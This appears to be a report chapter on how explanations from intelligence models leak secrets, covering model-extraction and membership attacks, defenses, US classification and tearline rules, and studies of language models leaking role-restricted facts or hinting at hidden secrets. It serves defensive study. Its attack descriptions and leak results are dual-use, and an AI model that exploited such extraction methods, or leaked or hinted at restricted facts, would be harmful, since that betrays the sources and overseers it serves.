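A successful attack that uses explanations doesn't prove that the explanations caused the damage, since the attacker might have managed with the scores alone. Oksuz and colleagues define the leakage that an explanation adds as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) - M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the success of attack A, o is the model's output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows and Q is the number of queries he may send. The two terms measure the same attacker's success with and without the explanation. One membership attack on a model of brain recordings was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them, so Δ was 19 percentage points.

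Many studies change several things at once, which makes it impossible to determine Δ from their results. One attack on image models in the review did very well with explanations, but a version without them also beat the older attacks by a wide margin. Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with predictions in a single attack, which did no better than the stronger of the two used alone.

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines Autolycus, an earlier extraction attack that uses explanations to choose its next query. The researchers ran Autolycus on six public datasets and five types of model, with a limit of 100 queries for the smallest dataset and 1,000 for the rest. One of the two things Autolycus takes from an explanation is a ranking of the inputs by importance. When the researchers replaced this ranking with a random choice, the copied models were on average just as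 good.

LIME is a popular tool that explains one answer by fitting a simple model around it. It sorts each measurement into a range, such as 20 to 40 trucks, and prints the edges of the range. Using those edges as starting points for new queries raised the agreement between attackers' copies of the model and the original by 6.7 percentage points on average, and by 41 in the best case. But LIME normally takes the edges from the quartiles of a background dataset, so they contain no information about the model, and an attacker with similar data can calculate his own. On a dataset about crops, edges calculated from a single example of each crop worked as well as the ones from LIME.

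The researchers then built Cutpurse, an attack that never requests an explanation. Its copies agreed with the originals 80.1% of the time on average, compared with 76.3% for Autolycus with full explanations. This is consistent with the results on gradients, because a gradient, unlike a ranking, can contain the weights themselves. The attacker in this study also had the advantages of seeing exact probabilities, knowing what type of model he was copying and having data of the right kind. When he had examples of only about a third of the classes, using the service's own edges scored 5.4 points higher than using his. The owner of site A is closer to that position, because he has good data on his own two plants and little on anyone else's.

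Withholding the explanations may achieve very little if a partner can submit its own cases and see exact scores. The partner could copy site A's model with five queries, one for an ordinary site and one for each of the four inputs, with that input raised by one unit.

### Which attackers an agency has to expect

Oksuz and colleagues sort attacks by the route through which the attacker gets an explanation. All five routes have a plausible counterpart in intelligence.

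| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | Likely case for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | He sends a case and the service explains its answer | A partner with direct access to the model |
| Attacker-derived | He works out an explanation from the scores | The same partner after the agency turns explanations off |
| Secondary disclosure | He obtains an explanation written for someone else | A stolen or forwarded report |
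| Privileged access | He uses access meant for building or testing the model | A contractor or a spy on the development team |
| Released global artifact | He studies a simplified version of the whole model | A summary model that the agency gave to outsiders |

Most readers of intelligence get a few written reports and never touch the model, so they can't choose which sites it scores, as nearly all the extraction attacks require. Otto and colleagues worked out what a reader can learn about a linear model from its answers on sites he didn't choose. If the model flags two sites, it must also flag any site on the straight line between them. If it flags site A and not site B, it must also flag any site beyond A on the line from B through A. For example, if A differs from B only in having more phones, the reader learns that a site with even more phones would be flagged too, which he could have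 guessed. In a model with 60 inputs, a handful of such answers reveals almost nothing about how the model would classify other sites.

Exact numbers make a written report much more dangerous. The owner of site A knows his own heat output, truck traffic and purchases, so a single report that listed the shares as numbers would give him three of the model's four weights. He could not get those weights from a report that used words instead, such as "strong" for the phones and "moderate" for the trucks.

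An agency should probably worry most about a partner service that has direct access and also obtains a report the agency wrote for an American commander. The service can practice on its own cases, as Luo and colleagues did, and then apply what it learns to the report. Either the access or the report, on its own, might look harmless to the official who approved it.

### Reasons written by a language model

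When a language model writes the explanation, it usually works from text that other software has retrieved from the agency's files, and it can repeat that text. If the file on site A contains the words "most recently on Tuesday", those words may appear in an explanation for readers who shouldn't know that the agency tracks phones. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) lists leaks of private data from prompts among the known risks of language models. Instructing the model to leave out the phones makes a leak less likely, but one is still possible because the words remain in the prompt.

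It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. According to Oksuz and colleagues, researchers have done little mature work on attacks against explanations in text, and percentages from tables and photographs don't transfer to those explanations.

A language model can't faithfully explain the score if the prompt leaves out how much the phones counted toward it. But including that sensitive line could expose the source.

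To test whether an explanation is faithful, an agency can cut the phones' share in the prompt from 2.4 to 0.2, leave everything else unchanged and ask for a new paragraph. If the phones still come first, the paragraph doesn't reflect the score. To test for leaks, the agency can plant an invented detail, such as a phone number, in the sensitive part of the file and search the output for it over many runs. The search will miss paraphrases such as "Key staff visit regularly", which still points to a source that follows people.

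The only reliable way to keep a fact out of the explanatory paragraph is to leave it out of the prompt. The agency then has to tell readers that the paragraph covers only some of the evidence, and must not present it as the model's full reasoning.

### What the defenses cost

A defense that works against one attack can fail against another. SmoothGrad, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and averages their gradients. The membership attack by Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing when it had only these averages. But Milli and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference to how quickly they could copy a model. Smoothing would therefore help an agency hide its past cases but do little to hide its model's weights.

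Added noise has the same uneven record. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another, a small deliberate distortion of the explanations changed the accuracy of stolen copies of the model by less than one percentage point. Readers can also average out noise that changes each time a report is issued. Suppose the agency adds random noise to the phones' share, typically about 0.4 in either direction, which is equivalent to one phone. If it issues the report 16 times with fresh noise, a reader who averages the results reduces the error to 0.1 and can count the phones again. The agency should draw the noise once for each site and reuse it.

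Differential privacy is more rigorous. It adds noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the result. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) first applied it to the tool that generates counterfactuals for a model of house prices. After 1,000 queries, a copy made with ordinary counterfactuals agreed with the original model 80% of the time. A copy made with the noisiest ones agreed 72% of the time, where random guessing would agree about half the time. But the noisy ones hardly counted as counterfactuals, because they raised the probability of the opposite answer by less than six percentage points on average, compared with 49 for ordinary ones.

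They also applied differential privacy to the models themselves, one of which used brain recordings to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed. At the highest noise level, the share of positive cases it found dropped from 90% to 66%. A proliferation model with the same loss would miss a third of the missile plants instead of a tenth. The loss could be greater with only a few dozen training cases, since it takes more noise to hide one record among 40 than one among 12,000. The privacy guarantee also covers only the training records, so it would not hide the six phones at site A, which the agency measured after training the model.

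Coarser explanations can reveal less and still be useful. If the agency rounds the phones' share to the nearest whole number, a reader who knows the weight can tell only that there were four, five or six phones, and an honest reader still sees that they mattered most. But removing details can fail completely against an attack that doesn't need them. When Magara and colleagues removed LIME's edges from the explanations, Autolycus's agreement with one crop model fell from 80.4% to 39.5%, but Cutpurse, which doesn't need the edges, reached 91.6% on the same model. Making counterfactuals less exact can even help an attacker. Khouna and colleagues found that two older extraction attacks worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest possible ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

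Query limits suit agencies better than companies, because a thief can open many accounts with a commercial service, while an agency knows who its partners are. But the limit would have to be very low. The attack on Shapley values took 100 queries, the attack on the digit network took 10, and a single exact counterfactual can be enough against a linear model. A partner could easily need more queries than that for a week of legitimate work. Limits also don't help once a report has been stolen.

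To guard against reports being stolen or forwarded, Oksuz and colleagues recommend limiting who can open an explanation, encrypting it, setting a date for deleting it and logging who reads it. They cite no measurements of how well these controls work. Intelligence agencies already handle their secret reports this way, and an explanation that gives exact shares deserves the same protection as the measurements a reader could calculate from it. People who are allowed to see the explanation still get the exact version, while everyone else gets a shorter one or none.

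## Classifying the explanation and deciding what each reader gets

Once the analyst knows what each line of her explanation could reveal, an official has to decide how to classify the explanation. The American rules are in ICD 505, ODNI's 2025 directive *Artificial Intelligence*. It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, which includes even site A's four-input model.

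### How ICD 505 marks a model's output

An original classification authority, an official with the power to classify information in the first place, first sets the classification of the model, its contents, its outputs and its processes. She can write these decisions into a classification guide for other staff to apply. The directive has no separate rule for explanations, but her decisions cover them because an explanation is an output that describes a process.

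The agency's chief AI officer then decides whether the model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data" that it has been exposed to. A model can meet this standard even if it has never leaked anything. Site A's model clearly meets it if the agency gives out exact shares, because readers can use them to count the phones. For a more complicated model, the agency could run the known extraction and inference attacks on its own system to see what they recover.

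If the answer is yes, staff give every output the highest classification and the most restrictive handling controls of any data the model has been exposed to. They may use a different marking only if established classification guidance supports it. If the answer is no, they mark the output as they would comparable work done without AI.

Here is what the highest-marking rule could do to site A's explanation. The markings are invented.

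| Line of the explanation | If a person did the work | Under the highest-marking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truck traffic is far above normal | Unclassified | Top Secret, phone compartment, partner's consent |
| The roof is unusually hot | Secret | The same |
| Known engineers' phones are there | Top Secret, phone compartment | The same |
| The plant bought suspicious parts | Secret, partner's consent | The same |

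The line about trucks is based on images that anyone can buy, but it becomes Top Secret because the model that produced it also handles phone data. The partner service that supplied the purchase records can't read the line about them unless it has access to the phone compartment. The explanation for site B also gets the phone compartment's marking, even though the agency has no phone evidence there, because the model has processed phone data elsewhere.

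The rule sets a high default classification because nobody can be sure from a large model's output what data the model has absorbed. The default protects that data until somebody checks, but it is needlessly restrictive when the output plainly rests on public material. The analyst could avoid the restriction by opening the commercial images, counting the trucks herself and writing her own unclassified sentence. That would be a useful check on the model, but her sentence would explain why she finds the site suspicious, not why the model flagged it.

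The exception for classification guidance is a better solution. The guide could list truck counts from commercial images as unclassified when the text leaves out the score, the weights and the other inputs. Someone has to write that entry and get it approved, preferably before a commander needs the report.

### Tracing each line to its source

An entry like that works only if the agency can show where a line came from. ODNI requires agencies to keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable, and to design their systems to carry forward the data's handling rules where feasible.

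For site A, the count of 40 extra trucks a week is fairly easy to trace because it came only from commercial images. The trucks' share of the score is harder to trace because it also depends on the model's weight for trucks. Training fitted all the weights together, so this one might have been different if the model had never used phone data. The guide should therefore allow release of the count but not the share.

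In a neural network the inputs mix much more thoroughly, and it may be hard to assign a share of the output to any one source. When a language model writes the explanation, software can log which documents the model retrieved, but the log doesn't show which document led to which sentence. A careful agency would give the whole paragraph the highest marking among those documents, or have a person check each sentence against them. The log needs strong protection because it lists every source behind the flag. Auditors will still want to see it, and the directive requires regular audits and a registry of models.

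### When public facts add up to a secret

ICD 505 also tells officials to consider classification by compilation, but doesn't define it. Executive Order 13526 allows it only if a set of unclassified items reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it.

Explanations are unusually likely to meet these conditions because they are meant to show which facts matter together. Suppose a second model looks for missile plants using only public data, and it flags a plant because of night deliveries, a new power line and job advertisements for a rare kind of welder. The owner of that plant, or of any other missile plant, could learn what to hide from this list of reasons. An official could classify the list and leave each item on it unclassified.

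She would have to say what the list adds, though. Here it adds that the agency uses these three signs together to find missile plants. If the agency has already published its list of signs, the compilation reveals nothing new about the method, so she cannot classify it on that ground.

### Telling readers that a model was involved

ICD 505 requires the agency to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they get. This requirement does not apply if operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent the notice.

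The notice carries almost no risk at site A, because "A model contributed to this judgment" gives the owner no hint about phones. It would be riskier in a report on one unknown courier whom a model had picked out of millions of phone records. The courier's employers might otherwise suspect an informant, but with the notice they might realize that the agency holds phone records in bulk.

Dropping the notice can also mislead honest readers, who may mistake a model's score for a person's conclusion or treat two reports that rest on the same model as independent confirmation. The directive doesn't say who decides that a notice is impossible, so an agency should name that person and record each decision. It could also keep the notice in the analysts' version and drop it only from versions shared more widely. The exception covers only the notice, so analysts still have to describe their methodology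 under ICD 203, and ICD 505 says agencies should design AI so that analysts can do this.

### Whether ICD 505 is still in force

ICD 505 implemented NSM-25, a memorandum by President Biden. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance" in June 2026. It is unclear whether that phrase covers ICD 505, but it probably doesn't, because the directive cites statutes and an older executive order as its authority. The new memorandum also requires agencies to update their policies once new guidance is out, which suggests that existing policies stand until then. The parts of ICD 505 on risk management and impact assessments rely on NSM-25, so their status is less certain. The rules on classification, traceability and notice don't refer to it.

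ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 505 at the end of July 2026, with a banner notice that intelligence policies were under review. ODNI doesn't appear to have published a revision since then. An earlier technical amendment removed provisions on diversity but didn't change the rules described here.

### Starting from the reader's decision

A marking limits who may read an explanation. To decide what to put in it, the analyst can start from the decision the reader has to make. A commander who can inspect only one site needs to know that A ranks above B, but doesn't need their exact scores. The ranking still shows that something sets A apart, but without the scores a reader can't calculate how strong the hidden evidence is.

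The table below applies this approach to five kinds of reader. Each row is a tier, meaning one version of the explanation for readers with a given level of access. The table combines the rules with the site A example, and no agency has adopted it as an official scheme.

| Reader | Decision to make | Least the reader needs | What the agency withholds | Who approves release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or auditor | Whether the model works, and where it fails | Weights, error rates, past cases and exact shares, with code numbers for sites and people | Real names and raw phone records | Whoever controls each compartment |
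| Analyst with access | Whether the flag is right, and what to report | Exact shares, dated measurements, counterfactuals | Identities of human sources | Whoever controls the phone compartment |
| Cleared customer outside the compartment | Whether to act, and where first | Likelihood, confidence, a ranking of sites, source descriptors, what would change the judgment | The phones, exact shares and exact dates | The agency that wrote the report, under its classification guide |
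| Foreign partner | Whether to act under its own law or collect more | Reasons approved for that country, the part its own records played, something it can check itself | Other countries' data, American compartments, free use of the model | Foreign disclosure officials, with the consent of whoever supplied the data |
| Court or public | Whether the government acted lawfully and with good reason | The grounds in outline, error rates, evidence that doesn't depend on the model | From the open version, anything that identifies sources and methods | The agency that classified the information; a judge rules on what a fair hearing requires |

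The analyst's row follows from ICD 505, which requires that staff be able to review, challenge and reject a model's recommendations. An analyst can't do that with only a score and a list of vague reasons.

An explanation is most likely to be held up in the last column, because site A's inputs have several owners. Under originator control, information may be passed on only with its supplier's consent, so the partner that supplied the purchase records can block their release to a third country. ODNI has separate policy guidance on originator control and several documents on foreign disclosure, including one on releases that need the Director's own approval. An explanation that uses only heat and trucks doesn't need that partner's consent, but it leaves out more than half of what drove the score.

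Readers in a higher tier also don't always see everything that readers in a lower tier see. An auditor may need all the weights and no real names, while the analyst needs real names but only one site's file. A foreign partner knows more about its own purchase records than most American readers do. The agency therefore can't produce each lower version just by deleting more lines from the one above.

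### Language models that answer by clearance

Writing five versions of every explanation is a lot of work, but a language model could produce them on request. In the simplest design, one model reads the whole file, gets the reader's role from the system and decides what to leave out. Almheiri and colleagues trained a single model to answer according to a person's role in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025). *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) criticizes their datasets as small and simplified.

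*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such models leak. The tests used synthetic company records with four reader roles, from intern to executive, and clinical notes with three. Each time, the model saw the complete record and had to give the reader as much as their role allowed. An answer counted as a leak if it disclosed any fact above the reader's level, even as a paraphrase or a rounded number. The ranges below cover three models.

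| Method | Leaks, company records | Leaks, clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 43–49% | 45–58% |
| A trained decision to answer or refuse, based on Almheiri and colleagues | 57–63% | 50–54% |
| Training on sample answers | 55–56% | 51–65% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6–17% | 10–38% |

The second method fails because it controls only whether the model answers, and when the model does answer, it repeats the sensitive details. Reinforcement learning did much better. The researchers rewarded answers whose level of detail suited the role and penalized each leaked fact. Without the penalty, the best model's leak rate on company records rose from 6% to 31%. Without the reward for suitable detail, it rose to 30%, and the model gave every role an answer of about the same length. The fully trained models rarely avoided leaks by giving wrong answers, since 94% to 96% of their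 answers about company records were correct.

Even 6% is far too high for the phones at site A. If leaks are independent, a reader who asks 11 questions has a better than even chance of getting at least one. The average also includes executives, who may see everything, so almost nothing can leak to them. If each role got the same number of questions, the other three would average about 8%. On the clinical notes, 72% of the best model's remaining leaks were approximations, which the researchers consider less severe. But revealing "about half a dozen phones" would do the agency nearly as much harm as revealing "six".

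The three models are small by today's standards, but Srivastav and colleagues found that prompting stronger ones did not close the gap. In their tests, every role could see everything that the roles below it could see, which isn't true of the readers in the table of tiers. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to trick the model into treating them as more senior, which a spy would try first.

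A model can also give away a secret without stating it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested language models that wrote stories while knowing a secret word. One model, told not to reveal the word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to check a great lens. When the stories were used to guess which of two possible secrets the model knew, the guesses were right 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for chance. A story gives a model much more freedom than an intelligence report does, so the rate for reports could be lower. But a model that knows about the phones might still dwell on who comes to site A and when.

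### Separate models for separate levels

The alternative is to keep the secret away from the model that writes for the reader. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that compartmentalization "goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. Raymond's company sells part of the solution, but people without an obvious product to sell make the same point. After reports in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to train models on classified data, Aalok Mehta, who once led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could give staff information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. According to The Decoder, models had until then been allowed to read classified data but not to train on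 it.

In the systems that German describes, the language model reads secrets but isn't trained on them. The secrets stay in access-limited libraries, and the software searches only the libraries the user may open. It passes what it finds to a commercial language model on a secure server, and many systems erase the exchange when the session ends. An analyst who works on Iraq can't get an answer about agents in China, because neither her library nor the model contains that information.

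This design may also ease the highest-marking problem. Training a model on the phone data permanently exposes it to that data, which under ICD 505 could raise the marking of everything it writes. The case for a lower marking is much stronger if the model reads only heat readings and truck counts, and retains neither after the session. ICD 505 doesn't specify whether erasing a session also erases the exposure, so the agency's chief AI officer would have to decide.

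Some agencies will still want models trained on secret files, because looking up files is a poor substitute for training on thousands of old cases. Separate models are then the safest choice, but building one for every combination of compartments soon becomes impractical, since four compartments can combine in 15 ways and ten in 1,023. AdapterSwap, a method that Almheiri and colleagues discuss, instead keeps one base model and trains a small add-on for each level of access. The system loads only the add-ons a user is allowed to use, so ten compartments need ten add-ons. The problem of compilation remains, because two add-ons together may still reveal a connection that neither reveals alone.

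Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon already separates the models themselves, using commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems, with different suppliers and security levels.

Separation has a more serious drawback for the model that raises the flags. A lower-level version that used only heat and trucks, with the same weights, would give site A 23%, too low to flag it at a threshold of 60%. The agency could share its explanation widely and in full, but that would explain the lower-level version's result instead of the original model's.

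An agency can keep the full flagging model inside the compartment and separate by tier only the models that write explanations. Each writing model would get a file that officials had approved for its tier, with the judgment, the reasons they were willing to release and, if they could release it, a statement that other evidence exists. Officials would still have to approve every file, but they would check a short list of facts instead of trying to predict every paragraph a model might write from the full case file.

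## Writing the lower-level version and testing it before release

An export-control office has to decide whether to allow a shipment of machine tools to site A. Most of its staff can read only unclassified reports, and its director has a Secret clearance. None of them has access to the phone compartment, so they can't read the analyst's report and need a tearline.

### What a tearline may leave out

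ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209) sets the rules for tearlines. *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that Congress had named tearlines in a 2004 law as a way to make intelligence easier to share, and that ICD 209 doesn't explicitly cover sharing with the public.

Threat reports under originator control must go out with a tearline. Finished analysis that combines several kinds of source is exempt, so the export office would probably have to request a tearline on site A. Its request must state who will read the tearline, how they will use it, and whether the request is routine or urgent. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request. They have 24 hours to answer an urgent one, but a request is urgent only if there is an imminent threat to Americans or the United States. A shipment that sails on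 Friday wouldn't normally qualify. The office can also propose its own wording, but the agency that wrote the report must approve it.

The directive lists eight kinds of information that a tearline may leave out, including details that identify a source, covert action and anything a court has barred from release. Sensitive compartmented information is also on the list, so the tearline may omit the phone evidence. It may also omit the purchase records if the agency's arrangement with the partner government restricts their use. That leaves the truck traffic, which anyone may see, and the heat readings, which the director is allowed to see.

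The agency can leave details out of the tearline, but the facts and judgments that remain must be consistent with the original. *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ODNI, ICD 208, 2017) extends this requirement to confidence levels and the language of probability, so the agency can't change "very likely" in the original to "possibly" in the tearline.

An agency may refuse to write a tearline, but it has to justify the refusal within the same deadlines. The export office can appeal to the head of the agency, and agency heads can take a dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. The justification needs to be written as carefully as a tearline, because a reason like "We can't release the phone data" would reveal that the agency has phone data.

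ICD 209 also has two credibility labels for unevaluated reports of threats inside the United States. Agencies write "undetermined" when they know too little to assess the source and "potentially credible" when they have some basis for believing it. The labels don't apply to a factory abroad, but "undetermined" would fairly describe a new model whose flags nobody has checked yet. Agencies must also tell recipients when their view of a source's credibility changes. If engineers find a fault in site A's model in June, the export office should hear about it, even though the office never learned what the model used.

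### Describing a model as a source

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), or ICD 206, contains the detailed rules on source descriptors and strongly encourages a source summary statement. This statement explains the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most to the judgment, and whether they support or contradict each other. Sanitized copies should keep this information in modified form and omit it only if necessary, although versions for the public carry none. An analyst who substantially changes a descriptor must say so and explain why.

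In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard that covers citing AI. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts can now cite a machine's inferences, judgments or scores and "how they were determined". A guide to the standard by Pangea Research explains that the same model can give different results with different training data, settings or prompts, so readers need these details to judge the output. For a model that identifies objects in images, these details include the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold. Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, lists precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the model catches). The standard's example for generative AI, reproduced in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, includes the platform's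 name and the whole prompt.

The standard concerns public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it also applies to all-source analysis, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that also runs on secret phone data. Either way, an analyst shouldn't copy the full citation into a tearline. The citation would reveal the training data and the threshold, both useful to an adversary, and a language model's prompt might contain the fact that the tearline is supposed to withhold. The full citation belongs in the original report, and the tearline needs a shorter description of the model.

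That description can start with the kinds of evidence the model used, as specifically as the tier allows. A phrase such as "commercial images and other sources" is vague but true.

It should also tell readers whether the sources are independent, which the analyst has to check. Suppose the partner's purchase records turn out to be a summary of an American report about the phones. The model would then have counted the phones twice, and the score should be 77% instead of 91%. The model can't detect this because it receives the purchase records only as a number.

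Readers will want to know how often the model has been right and what would change its result. For site A, the most informative answer to the second question is the phones, which the tearline can't mention. The analyst can still say that an innocent explanation for the trucks would weaken the judgment without reversing it, since the score without the trucks is 75%. The export office can use that, because its staff may know from shipping papers that the trucks carry cement.

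### Three drafts for site A

The trucks on their own bring site A to 6%. With the heat readings added, the director's version supports 23%. The model says 91%. For the unclassified version, the analyst considers three drafts:

- **Trucks only:** "Site A is very likely (91%) a missile-parts plant. Truck traffic there is far above normal."
- **Lowered score:** "Site A is very unlikely (6%) to be a missile-parts plant, although truck traffic there is far above normal."
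- **Stated gap:** "Site A is very likely (91%) a missile-parts plant. Truck traffic there is far above normal, but most of the weight rests on evidence that this version does not describe."

Both sentences in the trucks-only draft are true, but together they imply that heavy truck traffic makes a missile plant very likely. The office might start blocking shipments to every busy factory in the region. Or someone there who knows about a new highway near site A might decide that it explains the trucks and dismiss a judgment that hardly depends on the traffic.

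The lowered score matches its stated reason and hides the phones best, but it breaks the ICD 208 rule that the two versions must agree. It would also lead the office to approve a shipment to a plant that the agency believes makes missile parts.

The draft that states the gap is the only one that meets the rule without misleading the office about the reason. The analyst can check its wording against the model. The four inputs add 6.3 to the baseline, and the trucks account for 1.2 of that, or 19%. In the director's version, heat and trucks together account for 44%, which leaves 56% for the other two inputs, so "most of the weight" would still be true, but barely.

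This draft does confirm to anyone who obtains it that the agency has other evidence about site A. The trucks-only draft would often reveal the same thing to a reader who could compare it with a report on a similar site. If the existence of other evidence is too sensitive to reveal, the agency should refuse to issue the tearline and justify the refusal, since either of the other drafts would deceive the agency's own customer.

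The figures of 6% and 23% need care because the analyst got them by subtraction. When she sets the phones' share to zero, she treats site A as a place where the agency looked for engineers' phones and found nothing unusual, but the director doesn't know about the phones.

The difference can be large. Suppose, leaving aside the purchase records, that three in ten sites with A's heat and truck traffic also have phone evidence like A's, while the rest have none. The sites with phone evidence have a 77% chance of being missile plants and the others 23%, which averages 39%. If engineers retrained the model on heat and trucks alone, site A would score near 39%, because some hot, busy sites also have missile engineers. So 23% shows how much of the score the released reasons account for, and 39% is the chance of a missile plant given only those reasons, but neither is the agency's judgment of site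 A.

### Letting a track record stand in for reasons

Customers often trust a human source described only as "a source with a good record", and an analyst can describe a model the same way. Suppose the agency has checked 150 past flags with scores near site A's and confirmed 120 of them, or 80%. If the model's 91% were right, about 137 of the 150 should have been real.

The shortfall is too large to attribute to chance, since a record of 120 out of 150 suggests a true rate between about 73% and 86%. The version for the export office should therefore say 80%, and so should the original report, because the two have to match. On ODNI's scale, 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", so the number is clearer than either phrase.

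A smaller record is much less informative. Eight confirmed flags out of ten are also 80%, but they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. A model that looks only for missile plants may have a record of no more than ten flags. The agency could also count flags on other weapons factories, if it tells readers what it has counted.

The bigger problem is how the agency chose which flags to check. Suppose the model has produced 400 flags near this score, and the 150 that analysts checked were mostly at sites where they had good access or other evidence supporting the flag. If only half of the other 250 are real, the rate for all 400 is 61%. The agency can estimate the rate by checking a random sample of the remaining flags. If it checked 50 and confirmed 30, the best estimate for all 400 would be about 68%, and the agency should use that figure in the tearline instead.

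A past flag also has to be confirmed by evidence the model didn't use, such as an inspection or a seized shipment. If an analyst confirmed it because she saw engineers' phones at the site, the record shows only that the model's output matches one of its own inputs. The record applies to only one version of the model, so it starts again after retraining.

With these corrections made, and assuming that the random checks support the 80%, the unclassified tearline could read:

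> Site A is likely (about 80%) to be a missile-parts plant. A statistical model flagged it, and about four in five of the model's flags with similar scores proved correct when checked. Truck traffic at the site is far above normal, but the judgment rests mostly on evidence that this version does not describe. An innocent explanation for the trucks would weaken the judgment but not reverse it.

This gives the office a figure it can act on and a fair idea of its basis. But the track record describes a group of flags, and site A may differ from the rest. If the model has never flagged a site in that country before, the tearline should include that fact.

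### Replacing secret evidence with open evidence

When similar information with similar credibility exists at several levels of classification, ICD 208 tells analysts to use the information at the lowest level. The analyst might find that several missile engineers list site A as their workplace on their professional networking profiles. She could then tell the export office about the engineers without mentioning their phones.

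The model never saw those profiles, so a tearline saying it flagged site A because of them would be false, even if every profile is genuine. (Hiding the real origin of a case behind a second set of evidence is called parallel construction, and it causes worse trouble in court.) She could write instead, "A model flagged site A. Separately, public profiles place missile engineers there."

This distinction matters when evidence turns out to be wrong. If the profiles are fake, an office that thinks they caused the flag will assume the flag is no longer valid, even though its real basis is unaffected. If the phone data is wrong, the agency will withdraw the flag, and the office will wonder why, because the profiles are still there.

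Open evidence is also easy to overrate when the analyst already knows what she wants to find. A colleague could test it by searching for engineers' profiles at site A and at nine ordinary factories nearby, without knowing which site the model had flagged. If the search finds just as many engineers at the nearby cement works, the profiles add nothing. If the profiles came from a data reseller, the citation should identify who created the data and what the reseller changed, as Pangea Research explains in its guide.

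An open reason can still lead the owner to the secret one. If he reads that his engineers' profiles revealed the plant, he may tell them to be more discreet in general, and leaving their phones at home would be an obvious precaution.

### Letting a language model do the sanitizing

Companies that share reports on cyberattacks have a similar problem, because a useful report has to describe the attacker without identifying the victim. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda et al., 2026) surveyed 18 people who do this work. Seventeen named exposure of sensitive information as a difficulty. Fourteen thought AI could help find and remove it, but just as many lacked confidence that AI would do the sharing tasks correctly.

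The researchers then tested three models on four incident reports. They had added 92 details of an invented victim to the reports, such as names, email addresses and internal network addresses, and ten phrases that hinted at the victim's industry, size or region. Each model worked once with instructions to put privacy first and once with instructions to keep the report useful.

| Model | Instruction | Victim details missed (of 92) | Harmless details removed | Hints removed (of 10) |
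|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy first | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy first | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy first | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness first | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness first | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness first | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The privacy-first results are good, and the best is nearly perfect. But the models had to decide whom each detail belonged to, because a victim's network address looks like an attacker's. A date in the file on site A could pose the same difficulty. April 12 might be the day of a delivery, which the office needs to know, or the day the satellite passed over, which it must not learn. Vasan and colleagues conclude that the missing piece is a written policy on which details a report must keep and which it can omit. The approved list of facts for each tier would be such a policy.

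A clear policy isn't enough for every model. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) gave models 514 texts with security policies to apply, including 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. They broke the texts into 8,053 separate facts, some of them only implied, and checked which ones a reader could still infer after redaction. Blanking out words removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts. The most thorough method, having a model rewrite each text twice, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The task is harder than finding names and addresses, and closer to what an intelligence agency needs, because a phrase like "most weekdays since January" identifies nobody but still reveals that phones were the source.

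Tools that look only for identifiers can't reliably show whether a text is safe to release. Xin (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), a model removed "Iron Man" and "Avengers" from a comment about the film series but left "superhero movie", which was still a strong clue.

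Models can also reveal a secret by mentioning that they removed it. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, had six models draft documents and then withdraw one item before sending them. About half of the finished documents mentioned the edit, and about 13% let a reader who saw nothing else identify the withdrawn item. For site A, the revealing sentence might be "As requested, this version omits the phone data." Most of these remarks came before or after the document, so software can remove many of them. Deleting the revealing sentences from 1,239 documents reduced the number that exposed the item from 303 to 24. Warning the model that the recipient would see its whole reply was less effective, and 36.4% of the documents still mentioned the edit.

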